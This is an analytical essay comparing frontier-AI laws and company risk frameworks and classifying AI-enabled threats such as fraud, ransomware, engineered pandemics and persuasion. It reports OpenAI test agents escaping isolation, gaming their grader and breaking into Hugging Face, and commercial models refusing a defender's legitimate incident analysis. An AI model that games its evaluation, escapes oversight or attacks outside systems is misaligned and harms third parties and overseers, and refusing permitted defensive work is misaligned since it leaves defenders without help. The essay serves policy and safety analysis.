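New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act closely follows California's wording and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect on the same day as New York's law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law's definition as "virtually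 identical" to those in the California and New York laws.

California and New York both initially set their thresholds at a higher number of victims, according to an earlier California State Assembly analysis and the *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

| Law | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, earlier draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act before its amendment | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
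| All three laws now | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

Fifty-one serious injuries are enough to meet the threshold, even if nobody dies. Fifty-one deaths would score 3 out of 5 on the British scale. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization is about 24 million times higher.

A low threshold is reasonable here because the main duties are to assess risks and disclose them. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year. Wilson Sonsini notes that no earlier state AI law required such an audit.

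The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. But the company defines the capability thresholds in that framework, so it could set lenient ones and still be found fully compliant.

### One incident, and the model's part in it

The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up from many small events. If AI agents carried out 10,000 separate break-ins that cost $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no incident would come near the threshold. One self-spreading program that did the same damage would exceed it. Fraud falls outside the definition for the same reason, however much victims lose in a year. So do Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerabilities, in which many slightly harmful acts add up to devastation.

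The Illinois text doesn't define "incident". If a single group of agents broke into 10,000 companies over a month, using the same method each time, one assessor could count this as one incident and another as 10,000.

The model must also do one of three things:

- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
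- evade the control of its developer or user.

Because of the second item, the definition covers autonomous attacks better than attacks by skilled criminals using a powerful model. If an AI model attacks a power grid on its own and causes $2 billion in damage, the attack counts, but the same attack apparently doesn't count if a criminal closely supervises the model, unless the model also evades somebody's control.

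"Materially contribute" has no numerical threshold. It is unclear whether a court would consider a gain like the estimated factor of 1.4 in the laboratory trial material. The Illinois text excludes information that is available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook in its defense but not a rival's chatbot, so companies can't excuse their own models by citing each other's.

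The laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. This threshold is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of how easily a model can be misused, and it becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every nine months, as it did for image recognition, an ability that first took 4 × 10²⁶ operations would fall outside the laws' scope after 18 months, when many more developers could afford to train a model with it.

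### Speed, reach and irreversibility in the EU code

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths. According to the text quoted by Emergo by UL, a systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is much broader than the American ones, and a harm to fundamental rights could qualify without injuring anyone.

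The European Commission released a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the act. The code is voluntary, as CSET explains, but the act's obligations are not. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe characteristics that help developers recognize a systemic risk. Four of them match questions from the earlier schemes:

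- **Speed:** the harm can arrive quickly, possibly before anyone can reduce it. This is close to asking about warning time.
- **Reach:** the risk grows with the number of people and businesses that use the model, as exposure does in disaster research.
- **Irreversibility:** the damage is very hard or impossible to undo.
- **Asymmetry:** a few actors or events can set off harm out of proportion to their number, as in Bostrom's Type-1.

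A risk doesn't need all four characteristics, so the code can cover both a sudden attack and a slow loss of rights, but assessors are less likely to agree. Two companies could agree that a harm is fast and reversible and still disagree about whether it is systemic. California's threshold is cruder, but companies can check a risk against a number.

### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

Both kinds of law leave developers to work out how dangerous a particular model is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this by setting capability levels in advance. It concerns "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same financial threshold but gave the number of people only as "many individuals". OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe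 risks get attention in proportion to their size.

OpenAI tracks a risk most closely if it meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can describe how advanced AI would lead to the harm.
2. Measurable: tests can follow the relevant ability closely.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the scale above.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused the harm at that scale, at that cost, or with that level of skill using the tools of 2021.
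5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it from following.

The fourth criterion covers ease as well as scale, so a known virus can qualify if AI lets a less skilled person make it. The fixed date also keeps the standard from loosening over time. If OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's, small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model seeming to make much difference.

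The fifth is close to the prevent-only criterion, but either speed or irreversibility is enough to meet it. A virus that spread unnoticed for three years would qualify because by then nobody could undo the infections, and so would an attack that shut down hospitals for a day, because patients would suffer immediately even if engineers restored every computer. The criterion doesn't cover how much warning defenders would have.

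OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which risks to track most closely, and one is that the risk can be measured. Three categories currently meet all five: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI puts several dangers that researchers can't measure on a separate list for further research, including AI systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown. Requiring measurability makes sense for a company that needs a test to act on, but it is a questionable reason to track one risk more closely than another, because a risk that can't be measured may be just as serious.

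### High and Critical

Each category has two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training make known weapons | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a known or new biological threat without human help |
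| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI research | Is worth a capable mid-career engineering assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Does research better than people, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

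OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model rated High or Critical, and also during development if the model is rated Critical, since a model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous before any customer uses it. Under its framework, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

In the biology row, going from High to Critical involves both a more skilled user and a more dangerous weapon. A High model raises the N(D) curve, and a Critical model extends it to higher death tolls. OpenAI expects the Critical case to put millions of lives at risk.

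Anthropic divides chemical and biological risks in much the same way. Its CB-1 threshold concerns known weapons and people with a basic technical background, while CB-2 concerns novel weapons and more capable groups, such as teams with expert members. A model could in principle reach CB-2 without reaching CB-1, if it gave experts new ideas but couldn't teach a beginner to grow cells. A single scale of danger would hide this possibility.

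### Levels that companies have declared

Most of the early declarations were precautionary. The company could no longer rule out that a model had a dangerous capability, but had not shown that the model had it.

| Date | Model | Declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out uplift to people with basic technical training, and added safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI treated it as High in biology, as a precaution |
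| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution |
| August 2026 | Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | Astra | OpenAI declared it Critical in cybersecurity |

Anthropic made the first of these decisions under an older version of its policy, whose threshold was close to today's CB-1. The biological declarations are consistent with the laboratory trial, because a company needs much less evidence to say it can't rule out an ability than to demonstrate it.

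Before the February release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended going ahead by arguing that defenders need current models quickly because more powerful ones are coming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. OpenAI would first restrict criminal uses and later concentrate on helping people fix software flaws.

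OpenAI made a stronger declaration about Astra in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, less than seven months after the first High declaration in cybersecurity. The company said it now believed the model met the Critical threshold. It said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is slightly looser than the framework's phrase, "without human intervention", and the difference shows that applying even a carefully worded threshold takes a lot of judgment.

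In August, while still uncertain about Astra's capabilities, OpenAI paused work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also suspended some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI did not pause all development, though its framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model.

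At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the document dates from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. Updating an old document is sensible, but a company that has just reached a limit has an interest in where the next one is set. An advisory group inside OpenAI recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders, who are overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice. The Illinois text adds a modest outside check by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days.

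The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, which assessed the OpenAI and Anthropic policies in 2024, concluded that such frameworks do more good than harm. That still seems right, because without a written threshold, nobody outside OpenAI could have compared its decisions about Astra with its promises.

### Can people outside the company absorb the harm?

The laws and frameworks all address severe harm and what the model contributes to it. They differ more on speed, skill and irreversibility, and none bases its threshold on how well the rest of society can cope.

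| Question | State laws | EU code | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How large is the harm? | More than 50 victims or $1 billion | No fixed number | Thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Must it come from one incident? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the attacker's skill or number matter? | Not directly | Yes, if a few can trigger it | Yes, especially in biology |
| Does speed matter? | No | Yes | Yes |
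| Does irreversibility matter? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do outside defenses change the class? | No | Only indirectly | Only when choosing what to track |

OpenAI's High and Critical ratings don't depend on how well society is defended. The same model would keep its rating even if every hospital bought respirators and installed its software updates. OpenAI does cite the state of outside defenses as a reason for its thresholds. It worries that a High model could upset the balance between attack and defense in computer security, and that a new biological threat would meet "few available societal safeguards". It also commits to contributing to better cyberdefense and pandemic preparedness.

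There is a good argument for basing thresholds on a model's capabilities rather than on society's defenses. A company can test its own model but can't inspect every hospital, and defenses vary widely. If thresholds depended on society's readiness, developers would also have a reason to be optimistic about other people's precautions. The disadvantage is that no one can tell from a capability threshold when a restriction has become unnecessary, or which defenses would make it so.

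The Illinois text may also do little to help outside defenders. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the state's first anonymized public summary isn't due until 2029. This secrecy keeps useful details from attackers, but a hospital might not learn of an attack on another hospital unless officials decide to pass on a warning.

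Many incidents may never meet the legal thresholds. Under the Illinois text, an AI system's escape from control counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt, the harm is catastrophic, or the system deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how much an AI system can do without meeting these thresholds. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in, which he described as one of 80 known incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the grounds were consumer protection and public nuisance. The court has not yet ruled on his allegation that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards.

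The case is partly about who should pay for protection. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says, "The public should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier argued for spreading both the technology and the work of defense. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they call for a "resilience ecosystem" of organizations, systems and individuals that can withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI. They compare it to the better roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safe enough for wide use.

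The comparison with seat belts supports combining distributed hardening with government rules more than it supports leaving protection to the public. Drivers fasten their own seat belts, but governments require carmakers to install them, and police enforce the speed limit. Seat belts are also enough only because the harm from a crash doesn't spread beyond the people in and around the car.

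## AI-enabled threats sorted by each scheme

Most of the harm from fraud and ransomware falls on the people or organizations that criminals attack. The other five threats in the table below can also harm people who took every precaution.

Each column applies one of the earlier schemes. "M" marks an entry based on a count or test, "E" one calculated from partial data, and "J" a judgment.

| Threat | Bostrom type | Capable actors | Cost-exchange ratio | How defenses combine | Warning time | Reversibility | Usable layers |
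| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impersonation fraud | None (E) | Nearly anyone (E) | Below 1 for a callback rule (J) | Separately (J) | Minutes to days (J) | Partial (J) | Prevention, response, recovery (J) |
| Ransomware against unpatched systems | None (E) | Thousands (J) | Low with automatic updates, high in many hospitals (J) | Mostly separately (J) | Hours to weeks after a fix appears (E) | Mostly, with backups (J) | Prevention, response, recovery (J) |
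| Compromise of shared software | None yet (J) | Hundreds (J) | Low for the supplier, high for customers (J) | Weakest link among suppliers (J) | Often none (J) | Mostly (J) | Prevention by suppliers, response by customers (J) |
| Engineered pandemic | Type-1 with today's defenses (J) | 5,000 to 89,000 (E) | Far above 1 (J) | Weakest link against release, threshold against spread (E) | None to four months (E) | None for the dead, uncertain for society (J) | All three, if people prepare (J) |
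| Mass political persuasion | None, or Type-2b at most (J) | Many, limited by their audience (J) | Unknown (J) | Total effort (J) | Weeks to months (J) | Most of the effect on opinion fades (M) | Prevention, response (J) |
| AI agents acting without authorization | Type-0 or Type-2a (J) | A few companies, more soon (E) | Low for the developer, high for outsiders (J) | Weakest link among developers (J) | About six weeks in 2026, mostly unused (M) | Mostly, in 2026 (M) | Prevention, response (J) |
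| AI that favors a first strike | Type-2a (J) | A few states (E) | Unknown (J) | Mutual restraint (J) | Minutes after a launch, years before it (J) | None (J) | Mostly prevention (J) |

Only three of the 49 entries are based on measurements, and two of those come from the same incident. Another assessor could reasonably dispute many of the 37 judgments. For AI agents, the column on capable actors gives the number of companies that could release them, because there may be no human attacker.

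### Fraud and ransomware

Victims reported $17.7 billion in losses from online fraud in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). This includes $3 billion from business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment, and nearly $800 million lost to people posing as government officials. The average loss per complaint was about $123,000 for business email compromise and $25,000 for government impersonation.

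These losses are far below Bostrom's economic threshold, which is a fall of more than 50% in world output. They equal about 0.06% of the American economy, which is worth roughly $30 trillion a year. Even if victims reported only a tenth of what they lost, the share would be 0.6%.

Reported losses from all cybercrime rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or about 38% a year. Complaints rose only from about 790,000 to just over a million, so the average loss per complaint almost quadrupled. Investment scams account for a large part of the total losses, and victims linked only about 4% of all losses to AI.

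The police also give defenders some help. The FBI credits one operation against cryptocurrency scams with preventing more than $500 million in losses since 2024. This is central action, but it targets criminals rather than restricting voice cloning or any other technology.

Ransomware blocks access to a computer system until the owner pays. The FBI received 3,611 complaints about it in 2025, with reported losses of $32 million, or about $9,000 each. The FBI calls this total artificially low because it normally leaves out lost business, staff time, damaged equipment and outside repairs, and some victims report no amount at all. A hospital could lose its patient records for a week and add nothing to the total. Comparing it with the much larger losses reported for fraud is therefore misleading. Ransomware hit 14 of the 16 sectors that the US government considers critical infrastructure, according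 to The Record, a news site that covers computer security.

The FBI recommends precautions an organization can take by itself, such as keeping backups offline, removing default passwords and requiring a second step at login. They don't help a patient whose hospital neglected them, so the table has "mostly separately" for ransomware.

The cost-exchange ratio depends heavily on the victim. Suppose an attacker spends $2,000 turning a published fix into a working attack, then uses it against 1,000 organizations, at $2 per attempt. An automatic update may cost a small office even less, but a factory that has to stop production for an hour to install it loses far more. The update can still be a good investment for the factory, since a successful attack might stop production for a week.

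### Software that many organizations share

A ransomware gang usually has to break into each victim's network, but someone who tampers with a supplier's update can reach all of the supplier's customers. Those who install updates promptly are hit first, even though prompt updating protects them from ransomware.

Customers can reduce this exposure only by using fewer suppliers. If each supplier has a 0.1% chance of being compromised each year, a company that depends on 50 of them has a 4.9% chance of receiving tampered software from at least one. It could halve that chance by dropping 25 suppliers, but it can't inspect the other 25 suppliers' code in any depth.

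The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which distributes AI models and software to a great many users, was a near miss. The intruders obtained credentials for several internal systems, including code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company checked its published software and found it clean. The intruders were looking for information about a test, and someone with the same access who wanted to spread malicious software might have done much more damage.

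The same intruders exploited previously unknown flaws in a program OpenAI had obtained from another company. Any other customer running the same version would have had the same flaws and could have done little until the maker issued a fix. In such cases, defenders depend on the supplier's competence, which suggests that common security standards are needed more than restrictions on attackers' tools.

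### Mass political persuasion

AI can now be more persuasive than skilled people in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

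Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters practiced against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over human debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 300 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when restricted. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

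In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Individual vigilance seems to be a weak defense against deception. The share of claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether people felt their conversation partner had made things up. Voice clones are also hard to spot, but a family can call back to check before sending money. Voters have no equivalent check because there is no single transaction to stop.

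But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. This is good evidence that one conversation rarely changes opinion for long, but votes in an election held the next day would still reflect the temporary change.

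A campaign would also struggle to reach enough people. The participants were paid to take part, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. If a campaign got 5% of a country to have such a conversation, average agreement across the country would be about 0.6 points higher at first and 0.1 points higher months later. That could decide a very close vote, but it would require conversations with millions of people.

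Rival campaigns can also use AI, so their efforts may partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could then gain influence, since they can decide which positions their models can be used to promote. Central control over persuasive AI might therefore create the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It had switched off some of its product safeguards, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. About 700 of the agents went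 on to attack Hugging Face.

Many agents had received impossible tasks and were trying to fool the program that would grade them. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grading worked. Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their instructions and joined in anyway, while others refused. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the exact numbers are less certain than the overall account.

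The table gives about six weeks of warning time, but an assessor could also say that OpenAI had no warning at all, depending on which event they count as the first warning. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. The alert that led to an investigation came on July 19, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

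The break-in might have been easy to prevent. OpenAI found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. It also estimates that its monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made both findings afterwards, when it knew what to look for. It now expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

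Hugging Face had no control over any of this, but it limited the damage. It detected the intrusion with help from its own AI tools, rebuilt the affected systems and published an account on July 16, before anyone had told it where the agents came from. AI also helped it reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days.

The company first tried to do that analysis with leading commercial models, but they refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers instead. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safety measures, and advises defenders to have a suitable model ready before they need it. But the episode shows that restrictions meant to stop attackers can also weaken distributed hardening.

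In Bostrom's scheme, a more destructive version of this incident could be Type-0 if the developer would have run the test even without competitors, or Type-2a if competition led it to run the test. The damage would be the same either way, but preventing the Type-2a case could mean slowing a race, which requires an agreement between companies or states.

### Defenses against an engineered pandemic

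In 2022, Esvelt estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates could follow the simplest published procedures for making a virus, more than the 5,000 capable people he had estimated a year earlier. He started with about 2,500 virology doctorates awarded in the United States over 20 years, added at least three times as many scientists from related fields, and tripled the result because the country trains about a third of the world's such scientists. In both estimates, he assumed that a suitable virus is known, though he knew of no credible example.

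Gopal and colleagues estimate that if the genome of a "wildfire" virus became widely available while unscreened DNA was still easy to buy, the annual chance of a deliberate release could range from a few percent to the low double digits. They put the annual chance of a natural wildfire pandemic at no more than 0.1%. These are rough extrapolations from history, but they suggest that most of the danger depends on access to the genome and unscreened DNA.

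A respirator protects its wearer whatever others do. At the target price of about $200, equipping 20 million essential workers would cost $4 billion. The United States has fewer than 200,000 biomedical scientists, so equipping those who would look for a cure would cost under $40 million. In 2023, however, the vast majority of essential workers had nothing better than N95 masks. Tight-fitting reusable masks already exist, but fitting them individually is impractical for millions of people. Any country can buy respirators without waiting for others, although Gopal and colleagues advise making them locally because trade would probably stop.

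Germ-killing lights can protect people who don't believe there is a pandemic. At intensities already considered safe in North American workplaces, they are about nine times as effective against airborne viruses as an aircraft ventilation system that replaces the air every three minutes. Employers also have a financial reason to install them, since infectious disease costs American companies an estimated $300 billion a year in lost productivity. If the lights prevented a tenth of that, they would save $30 billion a year even without a pandemic.

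The lights still need trials to show how much they reduce infections in practice and whether higher intensities are safe. Gaps in coverage can also make them much less effective. In the 1940s, an older kind of ultraviolet lamp helped suppress tuberculosis in schools, but worked much less well where children shared buses without lamps. If each case infects three others and the lights prevent 90% of infections in the rooms that have them, the outbreak stops growing only if at least 74% of infections would otherwise have happened in those rooms. If each case infects 5.5 others, the required share rises to 91%.

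Monitoring sewage is closer to a best-shot defense, because one good network at major airports could warn every country. The monitoring doesn't require the public's cooperation, but acting on a warning does. Gopal and colleagues expect a substantial fraction of people to dismiss any alarm about a virus without symptoms as a conspiracy. They also doubt that elected leaders would risk their careers by imposing costly measures before anyone was seriously ill.

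DNA-synthesis screening needs a common rule more than any other defense does. Members of an industry group check orders at considerable expense, but Esvelt wrote in 2022 that it was easy to find other providers that presumably did not. He expects universal screening to cut access a hundredfold, which would reduce the number of people with access from 30,000 to 300, but a single lax provider could keep it close to 30,000.

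The four defenses therefore combine differently, although the threat is the same. A single entry in that column of the table is misleading unless it also names the defense.

### First strikes

AI could make a first strike more tempting if it helped a state find a rival's missile submarines or disable the systems that order retaliation. This would recreate Bostrom's imagined Cold War, in which a state could destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could be used to retaliate. Because of military secrecy, outsiders have almost no evidence of how close any state is to being able to do this, so most of the entries in this row are judgments.

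A government's beliefs about a rival's abilities may matter as much as the abilities themselves. A government that wrongly believes its submarines are easy to find could decide to launch early in a crisis. It can take precautions, such as building more submarines or spreading out its missiles, but a rival may see these as preparations for an attack.

### Which columns separate the threats?

A fair test needs a definition of success that doesn't depend on the columns. One possible definition is that defenders succeed if their own measures keep losses bounded and ordinary life continues, without anyone restricting the attackers' technology. Defenders meet this standard today against fraud and ransomware, but would not against an engineered pandemic or a nuclear first strike. It is unclear whether they would meet it against the other three threats.

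| Column | Fraud and ransomware | Pandemic and first strike | Does it separate them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom type | None | Type-1 and Type-2a | Yes, but partly by definition |
| Capable actors | Thousands or more | Thousands, or a few states | No |
| Cost-exchange ratio | Low or high, depending on the victim | Far above 1, or unknown | Not reliably |
| How defenses combine | Mostly separately | Weakest link, threshold or restraint | Yes |
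| Warning time | Minutes to weeks | Minutes to months | No |
| Reversibility | Partial or better | None, at least for the dead | Yes |
| Usable layers | All | All, or mostly prevention | No |

Bostrom's types succeed partly because his scheme gives a type only to threats that people can't contain by themselves. The column therefore records whether people can contain a threat more than it predicts it.

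Sorting the threats by number of capable actors fails because it ignores the size and spread of the harm. Ransomware and an engineered virus may both have thousands of capable actors, but only the virus can kill millions of people who never encountered the attacker. Fraud has the most capable actors of the seven threats, yet it is among the easiest to tolerate.

Sorting by warning time groups a phone scam with a missile launch because both can leave the target only a few minutes, even though the scam only takes its victim's money. The usable layers column shows that defenders could respond to both ransomware and a pandemic, but not whether they have prepared to, for example by buying respirators.

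The two remaining columns, reversibility and the way defenses combine, sort the unclear cases differently. AI agents and persuasion are close to ransomware in reversibility, because Hugging Face could rebuild its systems and most changes of opinion fade. But both are closer to the pandemic in the way defenses combine, because one careless developer can endanger everybody and voters have to live with a result that other people's votes decided. Shared software is in the same position as AI agents, because customers can usually restore their systems but can't prevent the compromise.

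This comparison is also very small. If each column assigned the four clear cases to two classes at random, it would have a one in eight chance of separating them perfectly, and the chance that at least one of seven independent columns would do so is 61%. The two successful columns are plausible because each has a mechanism behind it, but the match alone is weak evidence.

### Combining the columns

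Reversibility and the way defenses combine are more useful together. An assessor can ask whether one failure harms people who protected themselves, and whether anyone can repair the harm.

| | People can mostly repair it | It is mostly permanent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm stays with the target | Fraud, ransomware | Fatal car crashes |
| Harm reaches protected people | Shared software, AI agents so far, persuasion | Pandemic, first strike |

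Identifying the lower-left group requires both columns. These threats call for common standards for suppliers and developers, along with quick repair, but the case for restricting the technology is weaker than it is for a pandemic. The placement of persuasion is doubtful because, although opinions recover, a government elected on temporary opinions may make permanent changes.

Smallpox and ozone depletion provide a modest check on the table, because neither was used to fill it in. Both would fall in or near the lower-right cell. Vaccination was enough to end smallpox, but nothing equivalent could protect people from ozone depletion, so countries had to restrict the chemicals responsible.

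The combination therefore identifies threats that scattered precautions can't contain, but it can't show whether restriction is necessary. That depends on a third question, whether people can have adequate protection in place beforehand. For an engineered pandemic, this could become possible if the respirators and lights work as well as their advocates hope. Relying on them mistakenly would be very harmful, because nobody can test them against the virus they are meant to stop.

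The answers to all three questions depend on how carefully people define the threat. Ransomware that shuts down one company's payroll belongs in the upper-left cell of the grid. If it shuts down a region's only hospital, the harm reaches people who had no say in the hospital's security, and some of that harm may be permanent.

### What would move a threat to another class?

A threat can change class when attack tools spread or protection gets cheaper. The table gives an observation that would justify each move.

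| Threat | Harder for defenders to contain | Easier for defenders to contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impersonation fraud | People who ring back on a known number often lose money anyway | Loss per complaint falls while criminals use more AI |
| Ransomware | Attackers regularly exploit flaws within a day of a fix | Hospitals can install fixes without stopping work |
| Shared software | One tampered update disables thousands of organizations | Suppliers catch most tampering before customers install it |
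| Engineered pandemic | Someone publishes the genome of a credible pandemic virus | Essential workers have respirators, and trials show that lights prevent infections |
| Political persuasion | Repeated conversations have lasting effects | The effect shrinks as people get used to persuasive AI |
| AI agents | Someone repeats the July attack with a model anyone can download | Developers' monitors stop such attacks before they leave the test |
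| First strike | A state shows that it can track a rival's submarines | Rivals can verify that each could still retaliate |

Fraud would take a long time to become a civilizational vulnerability. If reported cybercrime losses kept growing at last year's rate of 26%, they would reach about $210 billion in 2035. At the average rate since 2020, they would reach $520 billion, which is less than 2% of today's American economy. A more realistic danger is that people stop trusting phone calls and messages altogether. Loss figures wouldn't measure that, so researchers would also need to track how often people ignore genuine calls from a bank or a relative.

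Ransomware could become less of a threat to large companies but more of a threat to small clinics that fall behind on security. National totals could hide this split, so the time each kind of organization takes to install a security fix would be a better indicator.

Persuasion is the easiest of the seven to test further. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the lasting effect of single conversations, but many people now talk to chatbots every week. An experiment that repeated the conversations for several months could show whether the small lasting effects accumulate. If they do, the measured entry in the main table would have to change.

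The move may already be under way for AI agents. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Once anyone can download such a model, the developer's monitoring no longer protects outsiders. Some users would then deliberately direct agents at targets, and the threat would merge with ransomware and attacks on shared software. Hugging Face's defenses would still be useful because they worked without the company knowing who or what was attacking it.

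The pandemic threat could grow much faster than countries can reduce it, because a genome can be published within a day, while respirators and germicidal lights take months or years to make and install. A country that waited for a genome to be published before ordering them would probably be too late.
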